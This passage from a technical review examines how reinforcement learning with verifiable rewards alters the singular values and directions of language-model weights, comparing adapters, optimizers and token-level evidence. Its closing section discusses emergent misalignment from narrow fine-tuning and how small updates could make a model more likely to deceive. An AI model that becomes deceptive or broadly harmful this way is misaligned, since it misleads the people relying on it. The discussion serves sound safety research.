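PiSSA also leaves the model's outputs unchanged at the start, but it directly trains the model's strongest components. It often learns faster than LoRA in SFT. According to Zhu and colleagues, *LoRA Without Regret* suggested that PiSSA should bring further gains in reinforcement learning too. They predicted the opposite from their own theory, because PiSSA would push RLVR toward directions that RLVR tends to avoid.

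One test compared PiSSA with LoRA on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B at ranks 8, 32 and 64, with learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00005 and 0.0001, and a second used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at rank 64. Over 200 steps, PiSSA showed no clear gain over LoRA on either model, and at the higher learning rates its training often collapsed earlier.

### Direction or step size?

PiSSA differs from LoRA in the size of its steps as well as their direction. Let $G$ be the gradient with respect to $W$, $\eta$ the learning rate, and $\alpha/r=1$. Under plain gradient descent, the first step changes $W$ by approximately

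$$\Delta W_{\text{LoRA}}=-\eta\,GA_0^\top A_0,\qquad \Delta W_{\text{PiSSA}}=-\eta\,\big(GV_r\Sigma_rV_r^\top+U_r\Sigma_rU_r^\top G\big).$$

LoRA's random rows have a length of about 1, so its step is roughly the part of the full gradient step that lies in $r$ input directions. PiSSA multiplies each part of the step by a singular value, and AdamW's rescaling weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. If the top $r$ singular values of a square matrix average 9, PiSSA's first AdamW step is about $\sqrt{18}$, or 4.2, times as long as LoRA's. A PiSSA run at a learning rate of 0.00005 would resemble a LoRA run at about 0.0002, which is above the range that Zhu and colleagues tested.

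Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came close to separating the two effects in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*. (Hanqing Zhu is also the first author of *The Path Not Taken*.) They trained with DAPO and compared PiSSA with MiLoRA, which starts from the $r$ weakest components of $W_0$ instead of the strongest. Training collapsed with both methods, and both had larger gradients and a higher KL divergence than LoRA. Starting far from the principal directions therefore did not prevent collapse.

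Two new variants keep the directions but drop the singular values. LoRA-RLPO starts with $A_0=V_r^\top$, the principal input directions at unit length, and $B_0=0$. LoRA-RLMO does the same with the weakest input directions. Both trained stably and outperformed standard LoRA.

The success of LoRA-RLPO is evidence against the claim that principal directions are themselves the problem. The comparison with PiSSA is imperfect, because PiSSA starts with principal directions on both sides, whereas setting $B_0=0$ in LoRA-RLPO also leaves the output side free. Zhang and colleagues report on a poster for the same paper that lowering the learning rate during training can reduce the instability, which also suggests that step size is an important cause.

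However, step size explains PiSSA's collapse better than MiLoRA's. The smallest singular values of a square weight matrix are usually well below 1, so MiLoRA's first steps should be shorter than LoRA's. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute both failures to direction and scale together, but that doesn't explain how scaling by very small numbers would make an update too large.

They also found that, after training, each adapter's changes to the singular values were concentrated near its starting directions. If the pretrained geometry strongly steered RLVR away from principal directions, one would expect a PiSSA adapter to move away from those directions during training.

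### When PiSSA beats LoRA

The results in *GeoRA* contradict the finding that PiSSA brings no gain. Zhang, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics using GRPO and rank-16 adapters. PiSSA beat LoRA on seven of the eight mathematics scores.

GeoRA applies the off-principal idea to adapters. It keeps the entries that are among the smallest 20% either in $W_0$ or in its low-rank approximation, and sets all others to zero. The adapter starts from the top singular directions of the resulting matrix, and everything else stays frozen. The table gives each model's average score on the four mathematics tests and its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test used to measure forgetting.

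| Training | Qwen: mathematics | Llama: mathematics | Qwen: IFEval | Llama: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 26.5% | 16.5% | 54.3% | 80.0% |
| Full | 33.8% | 24.4% | 50.5% | 75.9% |
| LoRA | 31.4% | 21.7% | 52.1% | 77.9% |
| PiSSA | 32.3% | 23.4% | 48.7% | 74.8% |
| MiLoRA | 31.9% | 22.4% | 51.9% | 78.3% |
| GeoRA | 34.0% | 24.5% | 53.7% | 78.7% |

(The same source lists identical scores for the base model and full training on three other tests. That looks like a copying error, so those tests are left out here.)

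PiSSA learned more than LoRA and forgot more, as expected from longer steps at a stable learning rate. It also learned more than MiLoRA, the opposite of what an off-principal account predicts. In a separate sweep on Qwen3-4B, PiSSA and MiLoRA deteriorated quickly at high learning rates, which supports this part of the earlier finding.

GeoRA did best among the adapters on both measures, and all four train the same number of parameters at a given rank. Its advantage could come from avoiding principal weights, but its starting scale also differs. Removing mostly large entries should shrink the singular values, so GeoRA's first steps should be between PiSSA's and MiLoRA's in size. The top directions of the masked matrix may also still overlap with those of $W_0$. A version of GeoRA with unit-length directions and $B_0=0$ would better test whether avoiding principal weights helps.

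LoRA can also collapse when it isn't initialized from the principal directions. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 5,399 of the hardest problems in a mathematics dataset. With LoRA, accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1 and 73.1% at rank 64, but 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. Two other adapters, DoRA and QuanTA, remained stable over a wider range of settings. DoRA separates the length of each column from its direction, and QuanTA builds the update from a network of small tensors. QuanTA's best accuracy was 84.0%.

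The number of trainable weights can't by itself explain the collapse. LoRA trains 348 million weights at rank 128, while full training changed all 8 billion and remained competitive. The learning rate may be involved, because Kazakov and Javat used the same protocol for all ranks, and *LoRA Without Regret* found no such collapse. Every method failed with a constant learning rate and batches of 64, so Kazakov and Javat lowered the rate during training.

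They also suggest that the best adapter depends on the base model's spectrum, which is flatter in Qwen3-8B than in Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B. But no adapter they tried got Llama or Apertus above 4%, so the experiment gives little evidence about which adapter suits those two models. They did not include PiSSA in the comparison.

### Training the directions with the spectrum frozen

Restoring the old singular values after RLVR kept most of the gain, but the values had hardly changed in the first place. In *ISO*, Zhu and colleagues therefore also froze the singular values throughout training. Their ISO-AdamW writes each matrix as $W=U\Sigma_0V^\top$ and trains only $U$ and $V$. The gradients for these two matrices are

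$$G_U=GV\Sigma_0,\qquad G_V=G^\top U\Sigma_0.$$

AdamW updates $U$ and $V$ separately. After the update, their columns are not exactly perpendicular unit vectors, so the method replaces each matrix with the nearest one whose columns are. It then recomputes $W$ with the original singular values, so training can rotate the principal directions but not change the singular values.

Zhu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on mathematics for 400 updates. They compared ISO-AdamW with ordinary AdamW and with Muon, an optimizer that makes the singular values of each update nearly equal. For both baselines, they tried several learning rates and reported the best. The scores are averages over five benchmarks.

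| Optimizer | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 13.36% | 15.58% |
| AdamW | 28.20% | 44.82% |
| Muon | 29.01% | 45.51% |
| ISO-AdamW | 29.41% | 46.98% |

On the 4B model, ISO-AdamW reached AdamW's final accuracy after 260 updates. This result corrects an earlier version of the experiment, which accidentally gave ISO-AdamW a learning-rate adjustment that AdamW did not get. The adjustment helped, and Zhu and colleagues are still investigating why.

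RLVR can clearly learn without changing the singular values of these matrices. The evidence that freezing them helps is weaker, because more than half of the 2.2-point lead on the 4B model comes from AIME 2025, a test of 30 problems, and each setting was run only once.

The size of ISO-AdamW's lead over AdamW also depends on the learning rate. In the main experiment, where AdamW had its best learning rate, the lead was 1.2 points. In a check with two random seeds on the 1.7B model, where both optimizers used a learning rate of 0.000001 and a shorter context, the lead was about 2.9 points, and runs of the same method differed by at most 0.4 points.

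The most relevant control also trains the singular values. On the 1.7B model, this gave 29.6%, compared with 29.4% when they were frozen. This suggests that freezing them isn't what gives ISO-AdamW its advantage, although the singular values may have barely changed in the control. If they shared the learning rate of 0.000001 and each update was a single optimizer step, each could change by at most about 0.0004, which is under 0.05% of a typical value. At the same rate, a direction with 2,048 entries can move 45 times as far, because all its entries change at once.

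Training only the singular values brought little improvement. A query matrix with 4.2 million entries then has just 2,048 trainable numbers. This small number doesn't necessarily explain the result, since a rank-one LoRA adapter for the same matrix has only 4,096, and rank-one adapters matched full training in Thinking Machines' experiments. The learning rate could again be the obstacle. Unless the singular values had a much higher rate of their own, they could hardly have changed, and the test would show little about how much training them can achieve.

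ISO-AdamW's advantage over AdamW may instead come from how it distributes its steps. In ISO-AdamW, the AdamW update changes every entry of $U$ and $V$ by a similar amount, so all directions turn by roughly similar angles. The effect of each turn on $W$ is proportional to that direction's singular value. ISO-AdamW should therefore put more of its change into directions with large singular values than an ordinary AdamW step of the same length does. If so, its good results are evidence against the idea that RLVR must avoid changing those directions. Measuring the share of each method's update inside the principal subspace would settle whether ISO-AdamW changes them more.

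*Pion* (2026) introduced another optimizer that preserves the spectrum, by multiplying each weight matrix by rotations on the left and right. Zhu and colleagues tested it in their own setup. Pion beat AdamW run at a learning rate of 0.000001 but not AdamW run at its best rate, and it finished 2.2 points below ISO-AdamW on the 4B model. They tuned Pion's learning rate only on the 1.7B model, so the 4B result may understate its performance. Still, Pion and ISO-AdamW gave different results even though both keep the same spectrum fixed, which fits the view that how an optimizer moves the directions matters more than whether it freezes the singular values.

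(An unrelated optimizer, also called Pion, appears in *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026). It filters the singular values of each update and does not fix those of $W$.)

Some optimizers favor the leading directions of the gradient rather than those of the weights. Chen, Zhao and Wen (2026), in *Spectral-Driven Adaptive-Rank Optimizer for Large Language Model Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that gradients became concentrated in fewer directions during RLVR. This concentration did not occur in SFT and mostly disappeared when the reward was random. Their optimizer, Ares, keeps only the leading directions of each gradient and achieved higher average accuracy than widely used optimizers. The leading directions of a gradient can lie anywhere relative to those of $W_0$, so this result neither supports nor contradicts the off-principal claim.

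### Protecting the principal directions during SFT

If changes to the principal directions cause forgetting, SFT should forget less when something holds those directions in place. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning*, from May 2026, tests this by adding a penalty to the SFT loss for each chosen weight matrix:

$$\lambda\,\big\|U_k^\top(W-W_0)V_k\big\|_F^2.$$

Here $U_k$ and $V_k$ hold the top $k$ directions of the base matrix. The experiments used $k=768$ and $\lambda=1$. With this $k$, the penalty covers 3.5% of the coordinates in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix.

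The name is somewhat misleading. In the 2-by-2 example with singular values 3 and 1, and with $k=1$, the penalty depends only on the top-left entry. Adding 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries therefore rotates the principal direction by 2.9° without incurring a penalty. The penalty does apply when 0.1 is added to both diagonal entries, although this leaves the directions unchanged. For larger $k$, the penalty discourages rotation among the top directions and changes to their singular values, but to first order it does not restrain rotation of the whole principal subspace toward weaker directions.

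The method was tested during SFT of instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models on mathematical reasoning. The last two columns show averages over six tests of general reasoning, knowledge, instruction following and safety.

| Model | Mathematics: ordinary SFT | Mathematics: with penalty | Other abilities: ordinary SFT (change from base) | Other abilities: with penalty (change from base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
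| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.7% | 26.0% | 43.3% (+1.7) | 43.4% (+1.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.8% | 39.2% | 52.7% (−1.4) | 53.4% (−0.7) |

The penalty halved the average loss from forgetting on Qwen2.5-7B and slightly improved the mathematics score. Llama had no average loss even without the penalty. Dynamic fine-tuning, which gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability, reduced Qwen's loss even further, to 0.4 points, but left its mathematics score below the base model's.

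These results are consistent with the idea that changes among the principal directions contribute to forgetting, but the effect is small. Penalizing all weight changes equally limited learning, so the choice of $k$ matters. However, that comparison changes both the number of restrained coordinates and their location. A penalty on 768 random input and output directions would keep the number the same. Comparing the method with ordinary SFT at a lower learning rate would also help, since any penalty can reduce forgetting by making the update smaller.

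Reinforcement learning with DAPO then started from the SFT checkpoints. Across the two models above and Qwen2.5-3B, the runs that began from penalized SFT ended with performance higher than or competitive with the alternatives. Part of this advantage may predate reinforcement learning, because the penalized Qwen2.5-7B model already led ordinary SFT by 1.4 points in mathematics. Comparing the gains during reinforcement learning from SFT checkpoints with equal mathematics scores would show whether protecting the principal directions makes later learning easier.

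## What the geometry says about which pretrained structures are reused

If RLVR hardly touches the strongest parts of a weight matrix, it is tempting to conclude that it teaches the model little that pretraining had not already supplied. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. RLVR leaves the largest singular values and directions of the base weights nearly unchanged.
2. Those values and directions hold the abilities that the model acquired in pretraining.
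3. A model can't gain a substantially new ability without changing them.
4. So RLVR mostly reuses pretrained abilities and adds little.

Zhang and colleagues come close to this conclusion in *Spectral Rewiring*. They take their editing results as evidence from the weights that reinforcement learning draws out abilities latent in the base model. The conclusion requires the third premise, which usually goes unstated.

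RLVR left the singular values nearly unchanged in the runs that researchers have measured, but a random update of the same size would too. The small change also isn't specific to the dominant structure. In the long 1.5B run, RLVR changed the weights by only about 0.3% of their norm in total, so if being nearly unchanged meant being reused, RLVR would be reusing almost everything in the matrix, strong or weak.

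### Do the largest singular values hold the pretrained abilities?

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, looked for learned structure in BERT (an older language model), Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared each spectrum with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the singular values of a large matrix of independent random numbers. For an $m$-by-$n$ matrix with $m\le n$ and entries of typical size $s$, the law puts the singular values between

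$$s\sqrt n\,\Big(1-\sqrt{m/n}\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad s\sqrt n\,\Big(1+\sqrt{m/n}\Big).$$

Weights start out random, so singular values outside this range suggest structure learned in training. BERT's MLP up-projection is a 768 by 3,072 matrix, so the limits are 0.5 and 1.5 times $s\sqrt n$. In the tenth block, this matrix had singular values beyond both limits.

Staats and colleagues then checked whether the corresponding input directions matched the main directions in which the layer's inputs vary. At both ends of the spectrum, the best match had a dot product above 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for random directions in 768 dimensions. Directions in the middle matched much less well, so the weakest directions of this matrix also appear to carry learned structure.

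Deleting parts of the spectrum gave similar results. In Pythia, removing the largest tenth of the singular values hurt text prediction badly in every type of matrix, which supports the second premise. But in the MLP up- and down-projections, removing the smallest tenth did more harm than removing some of the tenths in between. Even the smallest singular values can be sizable relative to the largest. In a random matrix four times as wide as it is tall, the smallest is a third of the largest.

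When Staats and colleagues removed BERT's smallest singular values and then fine-tuned it to answer yes-or-no questions, accuracy was about normal. When they fine-tuned first and removed the values afterward, accuracy fell sharply. They infer that fine-tuning refines a model mainly through its small singular values. However, the first model could compensate for the removal during fine-tuning, while the second had no further training. Briefly training the second model after the removal would show how much of the difference comes from this.

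So the strongest directions matter most, but pretrained abilities don't reside only there.

### Singular directions are not known to be skills

Zhang and colleagues go further than the second premise by calling the singular vectors of the base weights "atomic skills". They therefore interpret the off-diagonal entries of $M$, the update written in the base singular directions, as new connections between skills. This interpretation holds only if each singular direction represents one skill, and there is no direct evidence that it does.

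Singular directions are always perpendicular to one another, and nothing requires a model's features to be. Suppose a layer detects two features whose input directions $b_1$ and $b_2$ are 60° apart, and sends them to perpendicular output directions $a_1$ and $a_2$:

$$W=a_1b_1^\top+a_2b_2^\top.$$

The singular values are 1.22 and 0.71, and the input singular directions lie along $b_1+b_2$ and $b_1-b_2$. The stronger direction responds to the two features together and the weaker one to the difference between them, so neither direction is itself a feature.

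Now let training strengthen the first feature by a small amount $\varepsilon$, so that $\Delta W=\varepsilon\,a_1b_1^\top$. In the singular directions of $W$, this update is

$$M=\varepsilon\begin{pmatrix}0.61&0.35\\0.61&0.35\end{pmatrix}.$$

Half of this update's squared size is off the diagonal, so by Zhang and colleagues' definition half of it is rewiring, although training only strengthened one existing detector. In a large matrix, where a feature may be spread over hundreds of singular directions, nearly all of such an update would be off-diagonal. The finding that the off-diagonal entries carry most of the gain therefore doesn't show whether training created new connections or strengthened old ones.

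A second objection is that singular directions can change without changing the model's behavior. The scrambling test in *The Path Not Taken* relied on this when it rotated the value and output matrices together.

The singular values can also change without affecting the model's behavior. Doubling every entry of the value matrix (and its bias, if it has one) and halving every entry of the output matrix leaves the behavior the same, but it doubles every singular value of the value matrix, a drift of 100%.

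(In their August 2025 draft, Jin and colleagues extend the paired rotation to the MLP's up- and down-projections. It doesn't work there, because the gate between the two matrices multiplies each coordinate separately, and a rotation would mix the coordinates.)

The singular values and directions of a single matrix can therefore change without changing what the model does. For attention, it would be better to measure the product of a head's value and output matrices, because the rotation and the rescaling cancel in it. The studies of RLVR and SFT described so far measured each matrix separately.

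### Four readings of the same measurements

At least four accounts of what RLVR does are compatible with a nearly unchanged spectrum. They make different predictions about the weights.

| Reading | What RLVR does | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched core | Learns outside the principal directions | The principal subspace receives less of the update than chance would give it | No clear sign of this |
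| Reconnection | Keeps the old strengths and joins inputs to outputs differently | The gain survives when the old singular values return | It does, but they had hardly changed |
| Repair | Turns back directions that SFT had displaced | The RLVR update points against the SFT update before it | Untested |
| Small update | Changes the weights a little, with no special relation to the spectrum | Drift and rotation match those of a random update of equal size | Drift roughly matches; rotation lacks a random reference |

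In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues interpret the geometry as showing that RLVR leaves the pretrained core untouched. If they are right, forcing RLVR to learn in the principal directions should do lasting harm. PiSSA, which starts in those directions, did become unstable in several experiments, but an adapter that started from the same input directions without the large singular values trained well. The calibrated measurements in *ISO* don't favor this interpretation either.

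Zhu and colleagues, in *ISO*, and Zhang and colleagues both interpret the weight changes as reconnection, but they define it differently. *ISO* keeps the singular values fixed and lets the left and right singular directions move. Zhang and colleagues use fixed singular directions as a coordinate system and let the connections between them change.

One new piece of evidence comes from merging models. If specialists trained from one base keep its spectrum and change only its directions, we should be able to combine those changes in a single model. Zhu and colleagues did this with the merging method in *ISO*, using three models trained with reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to specialize in coding, tool use and long-context memory. Over ten scores, the base averaged 49.9, the best specialist 60.8 and the merged model 63.8.

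ISO's merged model did well, but task arithmetic, a simpler method that combines the raw weight changes without using the spectrum, reached 61.9, achieving 86% of the merged model's gain over the base. Most of the success therefore doesn't depend on holding the spectrum fixed. Small updates from a common base are also likely to interfere relatively little with one another. ISO's method also weights the specialists by how much their changes overlap, which may account for part of its lead.

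Zhang and colleagues also report that their edit raised an unreleased model's scores on six of seven agentic coding tests, with an average gain of 2.5 points across all seven. They report no result for an update reduced to the same rank without the projection, so the gain may come from reducing the rank alone.

Jin and colleagues argue that SFT first improves and then damages a model's performance on tasks unlike its training data, and that reinforcement learning mainly restores the lost performance. Their September paper supports this with card-game experiments that started reinforcement learning from many checkpoints of one SFT run of the Llama model. Reinforcement learning recovered lost accuracy on the changed rules only from checkpoints between 420 and 1,200, and generally did not exceed the peak that SFT had reached at checkpoint 140.

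They explain these limits mostly by the training signal rather than by singular directions. Recovery worked when the SFT model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the original problems, which gave the reward a balanced mix of successes and failures. They also note that many hands have several correct formulas. For the cards 5, 4, 10 and 7, both $(7-5)\times10+4$ and $4+10\times(7-5)$ make 24. SFT penalizes whichever formula is missing from its data, while a checker accepts both.

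Jin and colleagues also tested the repair account outside the card game, using SFT on long reasoning texts followed by DAPO on mathematics. Qwen-2.5-7B's average on six tests unrelated to mathematics fell from a peak of 55.3% to 51.1% by the end of SFT, then rose to 54.6% after reinforcement learning. On average, reinforcement learning appears to have recovered 85% of the loss, but the results on individual tests were less consistent.

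| Test | Peak during SFT | End of SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.4% | 52.1% | 52.3% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 67.0% | 59.5% | 65.2% |
| SuperGPQA (specialist knowledge) | 27.7% | 26.4% | 32.1% |

Reinforcement learning restored most of the score lost on TruthfulQA but almost none of the score lost on IFEval. On SuperGPQA, the score ended more than four points above its earlier peak. The smaller Qwen-2.5-3B recovered only about a third of the drop in its average score.

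The idea that RLVR repairs SFT damage has two further problems as a general account of the weight changes. First, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the reinforcement learning model from Qwen3-14B-Base made large gains even though they started from pretrained weights and had no SFT damage to undo. Second, the SFT update in the 1.5B sequence was 10 to 100 times as large as the RLVR update. Even if the RLVR update had pointed exactly opposite to the SFT update, it could have undone at most a tenth of the displacement, though RLVR may still restore a behavior without restoring the weights that once produced it.

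A direct test would take little compute: calculate, for each matrix, the cosine between the SFT update and the RLVR update that followed it. If RLVR repairs the damage from SFT, the cosine should be clearly negative. A value near zero would mean that RLVR recovered the lost accuracy in some other way.

The reading that RLVR's update is small accounts best for the singular values. If this reading is right, the spectrum of $W_0$ does not explain what makes the update effective, though the update may still be non-random in other respects. The geometry then gives no reason to think that RLVR reuses the dominant structure more than any other part of the network.

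### What changes in the model's outputs

The models' outputs give more direct evidence of reuse. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it by RLVR, one with DAPO and one with SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe. It compared each trained model's next-token probabilities with the base model's at every position in the trained model's answers to AIME problems.

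They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. If there are only two possible tokens and training raises the probability of one from 10% to 40%, the divergence is about 0.06.

The divergence from the base model was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Average divergence was highest near the start of an answer, where a model commits to an approach, and rose again slightly toward the end. Where the distributions differed, RLVR mainly moved probability among tokens that were already plausible under the base model. An SFT model trained from the same base model differed from it at many more positions.

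Meng and colleagues then exchanged tokens between the models. The base model generated the answer, but the trained model supplied the token wherever the two models differed by more than a set threshold. With SimpleRL on AIME 2024, replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens, or under 40 per answer, raised accuracy from about 8% to the trained model's level of about 25%. In the reverse exchange, replacing about 5% of the tokens in the trained model's answers with the base model's tokens lowered accuracy back to about 8%. DAPO's larger gain required more replacements, though still a small share of the tokens.

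This is good evidence that the base model can do most of the reasoning once something else makes a few decisions for it. But finding where those decisions were required running the trained model at every position. A large part of what the model learned from RLVR may be when to depart from the base model's usual behavior.

Small shifts at single tokens can also add up to a large change in whole answers. Suppose a solution depends on 20 decisions, and RLVR raises the probability of the right token at each from 10% to 50%. The probability of making all 20 correctly rises from $10^{-20}$ to about $10^{-6}$. Every token was a reasonable candidate for the base model, yet that model would never have produced this particular sequence in practice. (It might still reach the same answer by another route.)

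### Can RLVR go beyond the base model's reach?

Researchers usually study this with pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. RLVR might raise the 1% to 50%, which would greatly improve the model's score on single attempts but only raise its score on 256 attempts from 92% to almost 100%. If RLVR also reduced the success rate on another problem from 1% to zero, the base model would score higher on the two problems combined when both models get 256 attempts.

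Jin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and others in which base models overtook their reward-trained versions at large $k$. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tracked which correct solutions RLVR preserves, adds and loses. They conclude that current RLVR can make a model's existing successes more reliable while causing it to lose access to other correct solutions. In some models, the final answers became less varied even though the choice of each token became more uncertain on average.

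*ProRL* (2025) reports the opposite for a model trained much longer and on more kinds of tasks. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded every time, while the base model failed however many attempts it was given. At least four researchers worked on both *ProRL* and the paper by Wu and colleagues, so the two findings don't come from opposing camps.

A finite number of failures can't show that a solution was out of reach. After 256 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. Training on a model's own answers also doesn't confine it to what the base model could do. RLVR needs an occasional success to reinforce, but the first success can come late in training. For example, if the base model gets each step of a two-step problem right 1% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%,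 the model solves the harder problem 81% of the time and can then learn from it directly.

*ProRL*'s model is Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, the same model whose singular values drifted by only 0.01% in *ISO*. The best-documented example of a preserved spectrum is therefore also one of the main pieces of evidence for new abilities. If *ProRL* is right about those abilities, the third premise of the reuse argument is false. This has to be tested with the sampling experiments, because the spectrum looks the same whether or not *ProRL* is right.

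### Goals and dispositions

The argument about abilities is weaker when applied to goals. Even if RLVR leaves the dominant structure in place, it may not preserve whatever honesty, caution or helpfulness the model had before, because changing what a model tends to do may take less than teaching it something new.

Very small updates can have large effects on particular inputs. A 1,536-by-1,536 matrix with typical entries of 0.02 has a norm of about 31, so an update of 0.3% has size 0.09. If the whole update responds to a single input direction, it changes the matrix's output for an input along that direction by about 12% of the output's usual size. The typical change for an input in a random direction is only 0.3%. Such an update could alter the model's behavior in one kind of situation and have almost no effect elsewhere, while changing the singular values by at most 0.3% of the matrix's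 norm.

Research on tiny adapters also supports the reuse of pretrained structures. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only 13 numbers in a Qwen2.5 model, which then solved 91% of a set of school mathematics problems. Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes, which is too little to hold much arithmetic, so the ability must have come almost entirely from the base model. This is a stronger argument for reuse than any measurement of the spectrum. It also implies that a 26-byte change can switch a model from one way of answering to another.

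The switch can be harmful. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as poor medical advice. A single rank-one adapter produced the effect in a 14B Qwen model, and every matrix without an adapter kept exactly the same spectrum. Their training was supervised, so the result doesn't show that RLVR has this effect, and a rank-one adapter can still make a large change along its one direction. But the result does show that a model's dispositions can change while most of its spectrum stays intact.

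Staats and colleagues conjecture that a model's alignment may depend on small singular values, so that deleting them from a finished model could undo the alignment. Their fine-tuning experiment used yes-or-no questions, and they did not test whether any model became less safe.

One informal, speculative proposal is that reinforcement learning changes a model's propensities, meaning how likely it is to behave in each of the ways available to it, whereas SFT also changes which behaviors further training can easily alter. This fits the token-level results fairly well. However, the stability of the singular directions of individual weight matrices doesn't confirm the proposal, because its mathematical version concerns a different matrix, which describes how a model's outputs respond to changes in all its weights. Even if the proposal is correct, it offers little reassurance, because a change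 in propensities can be serious, such as when a model becomes more likely to deceive people.

All this evidence comes from small and medium-sized models, most of them from the Qwen family. The main measurements of drift and rotation cover models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues' counts of changed weights extend to 30 billion, and the editing and token-level experiments to 32 billion. Developers of closed frontier models don't release their weights, so outside researchers can't compare them before and after RLVR. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is much larger, and its weights and those of its pretrained base are public. It would be an excellent test case because it had no SFT stage, but DeepSeek published both sets of weights in an 8-bit format, and rounding at that precision would hide most changes as small as those in the 1.5B run.
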